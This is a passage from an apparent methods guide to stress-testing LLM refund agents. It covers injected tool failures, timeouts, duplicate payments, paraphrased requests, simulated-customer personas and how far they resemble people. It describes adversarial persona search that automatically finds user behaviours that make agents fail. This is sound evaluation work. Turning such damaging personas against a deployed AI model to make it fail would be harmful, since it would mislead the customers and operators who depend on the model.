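The model learns of a failure only through text, so the wording and position of that text are part of the test. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They distinguished errors that require repeating the call, errors that require changing its arguments, and errors that cannot be fixed within the conversation, where the model should stop and tell the user. They varied whether the model got advice on what to do, where the advice appeared, and whether the failed call stayed in the conversation.

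When a temporary error appeared only in the tool's result, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. The researchers then built a layer that leaves the failed call in place and adds a user message that describes the failure and gives one sentence of advice. On explicit errors in ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, whose 24 tasks mix visible errors with silent corruption. Part of the gain on ToolMaze may come from the advice rather than its placement in a user message. But even with identical advice, the form of delivery changed what the models did. For example, removing the failed call from the conversation caused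 a severe stopping problem in Llama models.

The tester should copy error messages from the log word for word and place them where the production harness places them. If that harness adds a note that the failure is temporary, the injector should send its errors through the same code. The tester should also hide the injector's own labels from the model. Iannillo and colleagues tag injected responses so that logging software can recognise them, and a model that could read such a tag might detect the test. Larger commercial models may be less sensitive to wording than the ones Woo and colleagues tested, but copying the real message takes almost no effort.

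### A refund that goes through without a confirmation

Suppose the customer's kettle cost £30. The agent asks the payment service to refund £30, the injector passes the request on, and the service pays. The injector then discards the confirmation and tells the agent the call timed out. The agent tries again, the service pays another £30, and this time the confirmation arrives. The agent emails the customer to say £30 is on its way.

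The transcript of this run shows a timeout, a retry and a success, which looks like a good recovery. Only the payment service's accounts show that the customer received £60. The tester therefore has to judge the outcome from those accounts rather than from the agent's report.

A companion run returns the same timeout message but never passes the request on. The agent cannot use the message to tell the two runs apart. If it retries immediately, it succeeds in the companion run but issues the refund twice in the first. If it looks up the order's refunds before retrying, it can handle both correctly. Running both versions shows whether the agent checks for an existing refund or just gets lucky.

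Several published injectors can produce only the companion version, in which the failed call never runs. The Strands Agents toolkit simulates a timeout by cancelling the tool call. It can also let a call run and then shorten, remove or corrupt fields in the result, but it has no built-in option to run the call and report a timeout. Iannillo and colleagues' injector and BENCH2ROBUST also return explicit errors without forwarding the call. In a test built on these tools, retrying a failed payment is always safe, so the test favours agents that retry without checking whether the first payment went through.

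One protection against duplicate payments is an idempotency key, an identifier that the harness attaches to an action and reuses for every retry. If the payment service receives the same key twice, it pays only once. This fails if the service doesn't check the key or if the harness generates a new one for each call.

Xu tested this kind of protection with lost and delayed responses as well as crashes. The original trials included these faults, but their records didn't confirm that any response had been lost or delayed, so Xu classed those results as unknown and ran new trials with confirmation built in. Each of the three simple configurations repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while the full configuration, whose target system rejects duplicates, never repeated it.

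The simple configurations repeated every added alert and every ticket update, but never a change of a case's status, because the target system checked the current status first and rejected a change that had already been made. A payment service that refuses to refund an order twice would give the refund agent similar protection, even if its harness did not guard against repeats. The simulated payment service must therefore have the same checks as the real one. If its checks are stricter, the test will miss duplicate payments, and if they are laxer, it will find duplicates that the real service would block.

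Even when duplicates are prevented, the agent may not know whether its first attempt worked. Xu also switched off the step in which the software checks the target system after a failure to find out what happened. In 100 trials on Linux there were still no duplicates, but the software could never determine whether the action had taken place. A refund agent in this position might pay the customer once and then say that the refund had failed. The tester should therefore record both the number of payments and whether the agent's final message is correct.

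The full configuration, with these protections, handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When Xu prevented it from saving its records, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The study used 24 constructed cases and replayed fixed model responses, so it shows how the software handles a retry but not how often a model would choose to retry.

That choice may depend on what the model knows about the tool. *Bridging Protocol and Production* (Srinivasan, 2026), a report on deploying an agent in a large company, recommends that each tool's description state what the tool changes and whether repeating a call is safe. A stress test should use the production descriptions unaltered, because a warning added for the test would make the agent look more careful than it is.

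### Failures in the model's own responses

The model also runs as an outside service, and its responses can fail on the way to the harness. AgentChaos, an open-source toolkit, injects such failures by intercepting the web traffic between an agent and its model, so the tester does not have to change the agent's code. It can turn a response into an error or a timeout, empty it, cut it to 30% of its length, garble its characters or put it in the wrong format. A failure can occur once, on every call, on 30% of calls, or on the first three calls only. Some combinations and variations in position bring the total to 65 settings.

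Its developers tested five agent systems, four of them on programming, mathematics and general knowledge questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, MapCoder, which passes work along a fixed sequence of steps, lost an average of 48.6 percentage points across the settings on a set of short programming problems. Three systems that debate, converse or revise lost between 18.5 and 24.2 points. Shortened responses did the most damage. They are less obvious than a crash, and existing diagnostic methods identified them correctly only 4.3% of the time.

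MapCoder was the most fragile of these systems with all four models tested, but the order of the other three changed. The debating system, for example, was second worst with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and best with GPT-5.2. These figures, from the project's website, only partly support its claim that the ranking is the same for every model and its conclusion that design determines robustness.

The tools keep working in these tests, although a shortened model response can damage a request to a tool, so the results don't show the effect of tool failures. A tester who wants to include model outages should measure their rate separately and inject them as their own condition, so that the effect of doubling tool failures remains visible. The tester should also check what form the injected failure takes. In a sample record on the AgentChaos package page, a server error appears as text inside the model's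 response, and a harness that retries only after a failed web request might not react to it.

### When a delay changes the outcome

If an agent waits for the result of each call before making the next, the model receives the same text whether the order database responds after 0.4 seconds or 4 seconds. The delay cannot affect what the model does next unless the harness adds timestamps or the agent has a tool for checking the time. Latency jitter would therefore make the run longer without changing the outcome, with four main exceptions.

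The most common is a time limit. If the harness stops waiting after 5 seconds, a response that takes 6 becomes a tool failure. The limit also creates the lost confirmation described above, because the payment service can still complete the payment after the harness stops waiting. An injector that simulates a slow payment should therefore let the payment go through.

Time limits can also apply to a whole turn. In the deployment that Srinivasan describes, a turn fails if its tool calls together exceed a shared limit. Suppose the refund agent's limit is 18 seconds and each call takes 2.5. Each call is well within a 5-second timeout, but the first seven take 17.5 seconds, so time runs out during the eighth, which is the refund.

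Without a limit on individual calls, a tool that never responds can use up the time for the entire run. Iannillo and colleagues allowed 3,000 seconds per task. They also injected a fixed delay of 30 seconds, which is only 1% of that limit, so a single delay would rarely matter. Depending on the harness's settings, the same tool problem can produce an error the agent can handle, cause a pause that doesn't affect the agent, or end the run, so the tester needs to copy those settings from production.

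Delays also matter when data changes while the agent waits. A human colleague might issue the same refund, or the delivery record might change from "in transit" to "delivered". Login tokens can also expire between two calls in a sequence, as Srinivasan discusses. None of this can happen in a static test environment, so the tester has to add such events to the simulated database and set a time for each.

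Some agents request several things at once, such as the account, the order and the delivery record. If the harness passes the results to the model as they arrive, jitter changes the order in which the model reads them, which may change its next step. If the harness sorts the results into the order of the requests, jitter has no such effect.

A customer who has waited 40 seconds may write "Hello?" or ask for the refund again. If the harness starts a new turn for each message, the agent may begin a second refund while the first is still in progress. To test this, the user simulator needs to send another message when the agent hasn't replied within a set time, rather than always waiting for a reply.

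### Simulated clocks and real waiting

The injector can delay a result in real time or use a simulated clock. With a simulated clock, it adds the drawn delay to a counter and returns the result immediately. The harness compares the counter with its time limits, so a simulated delay of 6 seconds still triggers a 5-second timeout. This saves a lot of time when an outage lasts ten minutes or a customer replies after an hour. It also makes delays reproducible, because they do not depend on how busy the test computer is.

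It is difficult but necessary to keep every part of the test on the same clock, including timeouts, outages, login tokens, database timestamps, the customer's patience and the time the model takes to write each response. If one software library still uses the computer's real clock, it will measure a simulated 6-second delay as a few milliseconds and the timeout will never occur.

Real waiting tests the production timeout code unchanged. But the test computer and the model provider add their own delays, so one run may time out while another with the same seed does not. A reasonable compromise is to use a simulated clock for most runs and repeat a small number of them with real waiting. If the repeated runs produce a different number of timeouts from the originals, some part of the harness is probably ignoring the simulated clock.

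### Counting timeouts twice

Adding jitter can raise the failure rate without the tester noticing. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the payment service's response times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for quantities with a few very large values. The median is 1 second, the logarithm of the response time has a standard deviation of 0.8, and the harness gives up after 5 seconds. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the share of calls that time out is:

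1 − Φ(ln(5/1) / 0.8) = 1 − Φ(2.01) = 2.2%

Runs without injected failures already have a failure rate of 2.2%. If the tester also injects failures into 2% of calls, the total rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.022, or 4.2%, so the 1× condition runs at slightly more than the 4% intended for 2×. Injecting failures into 4% of calls raises the total to 6.1%, which is only about 1.5 times the total at 1×.

| Condition (worked figures) | Injected failures | Total with uncorrected jitter | Total with delays kept below the timeout |
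|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0% | 2.2% | 0% |
| 1× | 2% | 4.2% | 2% |
| 2× | 4% | 6.1% | 4% |

The mistake arises because the 2% in the log already includes calls that returned too late. The simplest correction is for the injector to redraw any ordinary delay longer than the 5-second timeout, so that every timeout comes from the failure schedule. This suits most logs, because the recorded response times usually come from calls that received a response.

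Alternatively, the tester can let slow responses cause the timeouts and inject only the other failures. For a total failure rate of r, when a share t of calls times out, the injector should make the remaining calls fail with probability (r − t)/(1 − t). In the example, r is 2% and t is 2.2%, which gives a negative probability. A tool cannot time out on more calls than it fails on, so the lognormal curve overestimates the number of very slow responses and the tester has to fit it again.

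Suppose 0.5% of logged calls time out and 1.5% fail with other errors. A response-time curve with the same median and a standard deviation of about 0.62 reproduces the timeout rate, and the injector makes about 1.5% of the remaining calls fail. For the 2× condition, both rates have to double. Raising the median response time from 1 second to about 1.17 seconds doubles the timeouts to 1%, and the injector makes about 3% of the remaining calls fail.

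This second method takes more work, but it preserves the slowdown that often precedes a timeout in a real outage, which the first method removes. The slowdown matters if the agent has a time limit for the whole turn, because slow calls can use it up even when none of them fails. The tester should count those runs separately from tool failures, since every tool returned a correct result within its own time limit.

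## Varying the simulated user and the wording of the request

Customers reporting the same cracked kettle can differ in both wording and behaviour. Some may only phrase the request differently, while others may leave out the order number, answer every question with a single word and threaten to post a bad review. If the tester changes the wording and the behaviour together and the agent fails, it is hard to tell which change caused the failure, so each run needs one random draw for the wording and a separate one for the behaviour.

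A paraphrase changes only the wording of a request, while a persona changes what the user reveals, when they reveal it and how patiently they wait. Moving the order number from the end of the first message to the beginning is a paraphrase, but holding it back until the agent asks is a persona trait. Neither changes the £30 the shop owes the customer.

### Rewording the request

Equivalent requests should lead to equivalent outcomes. Software engineers check this kind of property with a metamorphic test, in which the tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the result, then looks for a difference. For the refund, two outcomes are equivalent if the accounts end up the same and the agent's final message is correct both times, even if the agent words its replies differently or looks things up in another order.

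If an agent succeeds with one wording and fails with another, that is weak evidence that the wording matters, because the agent's results vary even when the wording doesn't. An agent that completes the refund in 80% of runs, whatever the wording, will succeed once and fail once in 32% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Running each wording many times and comparing the success rates gives better evidence.

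The quickest way to generate paraphrases is to give a language model the request and a list of facts to keep, and ask for twenty rewordings. Translating the request into another language and back also works, as does adding typos. Taking real messages from the shop's logs and changing the details to fit the task is slower, but probably worth the effort because models don't write like customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models playing the same customers. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Twenty rewordings from one model may cover only a narrow range of what customers write.

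Suppose the original request is "My kettle arrived cracked. I'd like a refund, please. It's order 48213." A valid rewording is "hi, kettle was already cracked when i opened the box, can i have my money back? order 48213". The tone and punctuation differ, but the item, fault, time of damage, order and remedy are the same.

An invalid rewording is "Order 48213. The kettle arrived cracked. Can you sort this out?", because the customer no longer asks for money. If the shop's policy is to replace damaged goods unless the customer wants a refund, the agent should send a new kettle. But the test checks for a £30 refund, so it wrongly records a failure. The simulated customer's instructions still call for a refund, so in some runs the customer may object before the agent orders the replacement. The same wording then fails in some runs and passes in others, which makes the faulty test look like a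 real weakness in the agent.

A few invalid rewordings can distort the results considerably. If an agent completes 90% of runs with valid wordings, but one wording in ten is invalid and always counts as a failure, the measured success rate is 81%. More runs will not correct this, because the same invalid wordings recur. Invalid wordings also reduce the measured effect of tool failures. If success with valid wordings falls from 90% to 80% at the stress rate, the measured rate falls from 81% to 72%, a drop of nine points instead of ten.

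To check that a rewording is equivalent to the original, the tester can list everything that determines the correct outcome: the item, the fault, when it appeared, the order number and the remedy. A simple program can confirm that the order number is unchanged. For the rest, a second language model can fill in the same list from each rewording without seeing the original. A person then reads any rewording whose list differs. This would catch "The kettle has cracked and I'd like a refund", which suggests that the kettle broke in use and may fall under the warranty instead.

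Semantic similarity scores are less suitable, because "I'd like a refund" and "I'd like a replacement" are close in meaning but need different actions. The tester should also finish checking the rewordings before seeing any results, because rereading only those on which the agent failed will remove the mistakes that hurt the agent and keep those that helped it, such as an added useful detail.

### Building a persona

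The simplest way to set a trait is to describe it in the simulator's prompt. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) score each simulated user from 0 to 1 on each of the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions, and software turns each score into one of five descriptions. A user who scores below 0.2 for agreeableness, for example, is "competitive, skeptical, challenging". They report that some personas succeeded in 100% of attempts at a customer-support task and others in 50%. But the experiment had only 19 conversations, spread over five tasks and four personas, so one or two conversations could account for the gap.

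*A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) reports a much larger experiment. It models a user's identity, behaviour and emotional state separately, and the emotional state reacts to the situation. The model has 23 dimensions in total, each with a published distribution, so other testers can sample users from the same population. Across 64,698 conversations, the rate at which users achieved their goals varied by 15.8 percentage points.

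*From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas* (Zhang, Ling and colleagues) builds simulated users from synthetic operational data that has the statistical properties of real seller profiles on a trading platform. The personas have seven adjustable personality dimensions and ten adversarial types, which target five ways in which agents fail. When the researchers tested an agent that enrols sellers, the plain version failed on 61% of the adversarial personas. A version that used chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting, failed on 50%. Versions that explicitly tracked the state of the task reached the goal 75% to 77% of the time, about 37 points more often than the plain version, and this advantage held for both stronger and weaker models. The agent's design therefore mattered more than the extra reasoning. The 61% is not an estimate of the failure rate with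 real sellers, since the adversarial personas were designed to cause trouble.

They also found that the effects of a trait were often non-linear. Raising a simulated customer's impatience from 0.2 to 0.4 may do almost nothing, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 may change the whole conversation. Doubling an impatience score has no clear meaning, unlike doubling a tool's failure rate, which makes the tool fail twice as often.

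The other way to set a trait is to steer the simulator's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes as it processes text. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, usually by comparing the activations for text that shows the trait with those for text that does not. If h is the model's activations at some layer and v is the direction for impatience, the software replaces h with:

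h + αv

A larger α makes the simulated customer more impatient. Adding a second direction can make the customer incoherent as well. The tester needs access to the simulator's internals, which rules out most commercial models as simulators, but the agent under test can be any model.

*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a steering method of this kind, TraitBasis, which needs no further training of the simulator. The paper applies it to an extended version of τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent has to follow company policy and change a database correctly. The extended version covers airlines, shops, telecoms and remote healthcare. Turning up traits such as impatience, incoherence and scepticism lowered the performance of frontier models by 4% to 20% on average.

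Errors by the simulated user may account for some of that loss. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 872 conversations from this benchmark and found that the simulated user made an error that affected the task in 244 of them, or 28%. If a confused customer asks for the wrong item, the agent can do what the customer asked and still fail, as it can with an invalid paraphrase. The audit doesn't show how much of the 4% to 20% came from such errors, but at a rate of 28% the share could be substantial.

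A prompt can also change more than the tester intended. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026), simulated users of recommender systems became less choosy about what they accepted when the prompt made them more active. Real people showed the opposite pattern, with more active users giving lower ratings on average. The rank correlation was −0.37 in a large set of film ratings, but only −0.07 in a set of CD ratings. By analogy, a prompt that makes a simulated customer impatient might also lead them to accept a refund of the wrong amount.

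The tester therefore needs to check how each persona behaves, not just ask the simulator whether it is impatient. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) sets an everyday task that never mentions the trait and checks whether the model's actions show it. For the refund, the tester could measure how long the impatient customer waits before writing again and count how often that customer accepts a wrong amount. The impatient customer should accept wrong amounts about as often as the patient one. To choose between prompting and steering, the tester can copy the set-up in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), which compares neutral personas, personas with a written trait, and neutral personas steered towards the same trait, all with the same settings.

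### Searching for damaging personas

Xie and colleagues' method, TIPER, automatically searches for a persona that makes a particular agent fail while the task stays solvable. A persona is a set of instructions on how the simulated user should behave. It contains no order numbers or dates, so it can apply to any task in the same field.

The search starts from the benchmark's ordinary user. In each round, the agent attempts a few tasks with the current persona, and a language model reads the conversations, picks out a weakness and rewrites the persona to exploit it. Two checks on the text reject a new persona if it is unclear, contradicts the task or nearly duplicates an earlier one. If the new persona lowers the agent's score on those tasks, the program tries it on a second set, where judge models read the failed runs to check whether the simulated user kept to the assigned goal, the facts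 and the limits of the task. If the user broke these rules in too many of the failed runs, the program discards the persona.

The program then compares the remaining personas task by task. It drops a persona if another is at least as damaging on every task and more damaging on at least one, so two personas that expose different weaknesses can both stay. If more than a fixed number remain, it keeps those that give the agent the lowest average scores. After the last round, it selects the persona that gives the agent the lowest average score on the second set of tasks and tests it on a third set not used in the search.

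With GPT-5.4 as the agent, average scores fell in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points. The fields included customer service, mathematics, coding and food delivery. In telecoms support the score fell from 81.5% to 56.2%, and in shop support from 78.4% to 71.6%. Xie and colleagues repeated the search for six other agents in four of these fields, and the median fall over all seven agents was 22.9 points. The simulated customers who lowered scores typically gave little information, added their requests one at a time or insisted on handling one step at a time. Agents often responded by trusting what the customer said without checking it.

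The solvability checks seem to have worked. People reviewed 150 failed runs that the judges had accepted. They considered the task valid in 148 and found an identifiable mistake by the agent in 143. The checks also made the search more effective. When Xie and colleagues removed the judges' check, the telecoms persona lowered GPT-5.4's score by 10.5 points instead of 25.3. This may be because an unchecked search finds ways to spoil particular tasks, and these don't work on new tasks.

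The damage a persona does depends heavily on which model plays the customer. GPT-5.4 played the customer during the search. When other models played the same telecoms persona, the agent's score fell by only 4.3 points with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 4.9 with Claude Sonnet 5. The agent's weakness was therefore partly to the way GPT-5.4 acted out the instructions, and a tester should try a damaging persona with a second model as the customer before redesigning the agent around it.

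A persona found by search cannot be used to estimate average performance, because the program selected it for lowering the agent's score. Suppose 20 personas are equally difficult, the agent's true success rate is 80% with each, and the tester runs each one 50 times. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 69% by chance. TIPER avoids this error by testing the chosen persona on new tasks, but its result still describes one extreme customer. If 2% of telecoms customers behaved like that persona and the rest like the ordinary simulated user, the average score would be about 81.0%. If 20% did, it would be 76.4%. We cannot learn from the search which figure is closer to the truth. The search is useful for finding faults to fix, and its runs belong in a separate report from the randomly drawn ones.

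### Whether simulated users behave like people

All these methods use a language model to play the customer, and the main objection is that models may not behave like real customers. Several groups have tested this by having people play the same roles.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. To choose them, the researchers ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in four tasks each, with GPT-4o still as the agent. Most groups had about 40 people.

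The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants. With simulated customers, the average over the 18 tasks was 50%, because of how the researchers had chosen them. The two averages are close, but they conceal larger errors in opposite directions. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it managed only 39.0%. Seshadri and colleagues summarise such gaps with a calibration error, where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with humans and simulated users at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations:

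error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

For the American participants, it came to 15.1 percentage points.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the tasks were selected. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the lowest group were probably possible for the agent. Selection can't explain the 21-point drop on the moderate tasks. The agent completed about 68% of all the shop tasks with simulated customers, so the 60% group would probably have scored slightly higher on a second attempt.

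The simulation also represented some people better than others. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 respectively. In failed conversations with simulated customers, the researchers blamed the agent alone in 49% and the user alone in 40%. In failed conversations with people, they blamed the agent alone in 24% and the user alone in 62%. A tester who sees only simulated failures may therefore focus on how the agent carries out actions and overlook how it handles misunderstandings.

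The choice of simulator also affects the agent's success rate. Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 shop tasks with the same agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who switches simulators between the 1× and 2× runs could mistake a difference of this size for the effect of tool failures.

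Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran a larger study with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shop tasks, with three different people for each task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Simulated customers made the agent's job easier because they volunteered details such as the order number at the start, cooperated when the agent made mistakes and rarely got angry.

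To compare simulators, the researchers built a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores: four for behaviour (style, how the user gives information, how they ask for clarification and how they react to errors), one for whether the agent succeeds as often as with people, and one for whether the simulator rates the agent as people do. For each behaviour, they compare the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

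100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

As a simulated user, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of 48 out of 100. The best simulator, based on DeepSeek V3.1, had an overall index of 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

The researchers tried telling the simulator to behave more like a person, using GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks with a persona prompt based on their own findings. Some behaviours moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 percentage points. This was a small trial of one prompt, so it doesn't rule out better ones.

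In both studies, people followed instructions about an imaginary order. Someone who has bought a kettle knows more about it and cares more about the refund than a paid participant does, so some of the participants' mistakes may come from role-playing. The simulated customers differed from people playing the same role, but real customers may differ from both.

*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with a study of human participants, in situations where the user's goals partly conflicted with the AI's. The simulations reproduced the effects of personality fairly well but did not seem to capture how strongly people react to the AI's visible attributes. Tool failures make an agent visibly slower and more apologetic. If simulated customers tolerate this better than real ones, the test will underestimate the damage from doubling the failure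 rate.

### Checking and improving the simulator

A tester could measure how human the simulator is before relying on it. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested such measurements by introducing ten faults into a simulator and checking whether existing evaluation methods gave the faulty simulator a lower score. The faults included pursuing a different goal, dropping requirements, stopping early, approving broken work and favouring a particular agent. Methods from three earlier studies detected six, five and six of the ten faults. None detected the favouritism, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users who approved broken work than for normal ones.

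They also tested the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index. It ranked a normal set of conversations above a faulty one only 58% of the time, against 50% by chance, even when every conversation in the faulty set contained favouritism. A simulator can therefore resemble people in style and still distort a comparison between two agents.

Their own method detected all ten faults. It checks whether the simulator ranks agents in the right order, whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and character of the person they represent. The researchers designed both the faults and the method, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The group comparison missed the users who stopped early, because the normal simulator's conversations ran longer than real people's and cutting them short made the simulator look more realistic.

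Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on products such as web apps and games. No simulator was best on all three levels. This is probably true for customer service too, although the setting is different. For the refund agent, the tester should compare message lengths and politeness with the logs, and also check in every run that the simulated customer asked for the right refund and did not accept a wrong one.

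In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) accept that ordinary simulators are too cooperative and try to correct this with personas learned from human conversations. A language model repeatedly edits the code of a program that writes personas. After each edit, the personas hold conversations with an agent, and the researchers score the results in two ways. A classifier estimates how likely each conversation is to involve a real person, using 19 features such as message length and how often the user pushes back. A second score measures whether the personas as a group cover the range of human behaviour, to prevent the program from producing only one convincing character. For customer service, the human examples were 495 conversations collected by Zhou, Sun and colleagues.

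The edited programs replaced vague traits such as "terse" with specific instructions, for example to leave the order number out of the first message or answer only one question at a time. On the shop tasks, similarity to people on the four behavioural scores rose from 35.1 to 76.5 out of 100, compared with 87.8 for people themselves. Some improvement was almost certain because the search rewarded these same features. Better evidence comes from a blind test in which sixteen people judged users in 87 conversations. They judged the new personas to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the ordinary simulator.

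Chopra and colleagues also trained two versions of an agent, one on conversations with the ordinary simulator and one on a mixture that included the new personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first version succeeded 29.5% of the time and the second 36.4%. They describe this 6.9-percentage-point difference as a 23% improvement. If the chats were split evenly between the versions, the standard error of the difference would be about six points, so the raw difference could easily be due to chance. However, an analysis that allowed for differences between tasks showed a larger advantage for the second version.

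This work partly answers the objection by showing that simulated customers can be much less uniform and can pass for people in a transcript. It doesn't show that an agent succeeds equally often with these personas and with real customers, which is what a stress test needs. The method also requires human conversations from the same field, which a new shop may not have.

A tester can close some of the remaining gap with a small human study. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for the broad comparison, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the main conclusions hold. They also advise using one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and another to evaluate it. For the refund agent, the human set should include some runs with tool failures, because simulated users' patience is most likely to produce misleading results there.

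### Choosing how often each persona appears

Even perfectly realistic personas give a misleading average success rate if their proportions in the test don't match those among real customers. The average across customers is Σ wᵢsᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of customers who resemble persona i and sᵢ is the agent's success rate with that persona.

*ECom-Bench* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured success rates for eight kinds of customer, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen-Max simulating the customer. GPT-4o is an old model, but the results show how much the overall success rate can depend on the weight given to each kind of customer. The table lists the measured rates beside invented traffic shares.

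| Simulated customer | Success rate | Equal share | Traffic share (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, patient, clear | 58.3% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Angry, patient, clear | 55.0% | 12.5% | 8% |
| Calm, impatient, clear | 48.1% | 12.5% | 15% |
| Angry, impatient, clear | 46.6% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Calm, patient, vague | 45.0% | 12.5% | 12% |
| Angry, patient, vague | 45.0% | 12.5% | 2% |
| Calm, impatient, vague | 45.0% | 12.5% | 5% |
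| Angry, impatient, vague | 40.0% | 12.5% | 3% |
| Weighted average | | 47.9% | 52.8% |

The same agent scores 47.9% with equal shares and 52.8% with the traffic shares. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks, because Wang and colleagues chose 20 tasks where the persona made a large difference.

To estimate how common each type of customer is, the tester can label a random sample of a few hundred refund conversations from the logs. Labels based on behaviour are easier to apply consistently than those based on character. For example, a reader can record whether the first message names the product and the problem, instead of deciding whether the customer is "vague". A language model can label a larger sample if people check some of its labels.

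The sample should come from refund requests, because people asking about opening hours are likely to be calmer. The labels should rely mainly on what customers do before the agent's replies can affect their mood. Otherwise, customers angered by a bad agent will be labelled as impatient from the start, and the test will overstate how many such customers the shop gets. Logs also leave out customers who gave up on the chat and phoned instead, who may well be the least patient.

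Counting combinations of traits matters because traits tend to occur together. In the invented shares, 18% of customers are angry, 28% are impatient and 22% are vague. If these traits were independent, 1.1% of customers would have all three, but 3% do. A tester who drew each trait separately would simulate too few of the customers the agent handles worst.

Once the tester knows each persona's share of the traffic, they can draw personas in those proportions, or run each persona equally often and weight the results afterwards. The second method gives more information about rare customers, and if the traffic changes, the tester can recalculate the average without new runs.

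A shop that has never used a chat agent may still have emails or transcripts from its human support staff. Data from elsewhere can also help if it comes from a similar field. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) built personas from months of anonymised user activity to predict which of two designs users would prefer. The quality of its predictions depended on how well the data source matched the field, and public data did about as well as the platform's own. Predicting a preference is easier than reproducing a whole conversation, so this result only mildly supports borrowing traffic shares.

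Testers with no data usually draw personas uniformly, so that each is equally likely. This isn't neutral, because in this example it assumes that half of all customers are angry, half are impatient and half are vague. The weights also depend on how the tester wrote the list. If the tester split the customer who is angry, impatient and vague into two versions, one who types in capitals and one who threatens to leave, that customer's total weight would rise from one in eight (12.5%) to two in nine (22.2%) without any change in the shop's traffic.

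The average from a uniform draw therefore describes the tester's list of personas, not the shop's customers. The results for each persona still limit what the agent's real average could be, which must lie between 40.0% and 58.3% for any mix of these eight personas. If the shop is confident that at least half of its customers are calm, patient and clear, the lower limit rises to about 49%.

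## Planning the runs and reading the distribution of outcomes

Eight personas, five wordings, two delay settings and three failure rates make 240 combinations, so running 40 tasks once under each would take 9,600 runs. To avoid running that many, the tester can fix the number of runs and draw the conditions for each one at random.

### Testing every combination or drawing at random

Testing every combination of conditions (a factorial design) shows which condition causes a loss and whether two conditions together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, which is a type of interaction. In an invented example, doubling the failure rate lowers the agent's success with patient customers from 92% to 89%, and with impatient customers from 86% to 71%. The average drop is 9 points, but it is 3 points for patient customers and 15 for impatient ones.

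*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) used a factorial design, testing 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort. Each combination had three attempts at each of 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. One model did not run in one harness, which left 53,100 runs. Average success rates differed little between harnesses, ranging from 42.9% to 45.2%, but GPT-6.1 Sol completed only 53.2% of its runs in the Claude Code harness, compared with 62.6% to 64.7% in the other four.

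An interaction between model and harness can reverse the ranking of two models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, tested models in several harnesses on 45 programming tasks. In one harness, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scored 36.1% and MiniMax M3 scored 30.6%. In another, DeepSeek scored 32.2% and MiniMax scored 62.8%.

Drawing conditions at random takes fewer runs and estimates the agent's average success over a stated mix of conditions, but rare conditions seldom come up. In 400 runs, a persona that makes up 3% of customers will appear about 12 times, too few to measure the agent's success rate with that persona.

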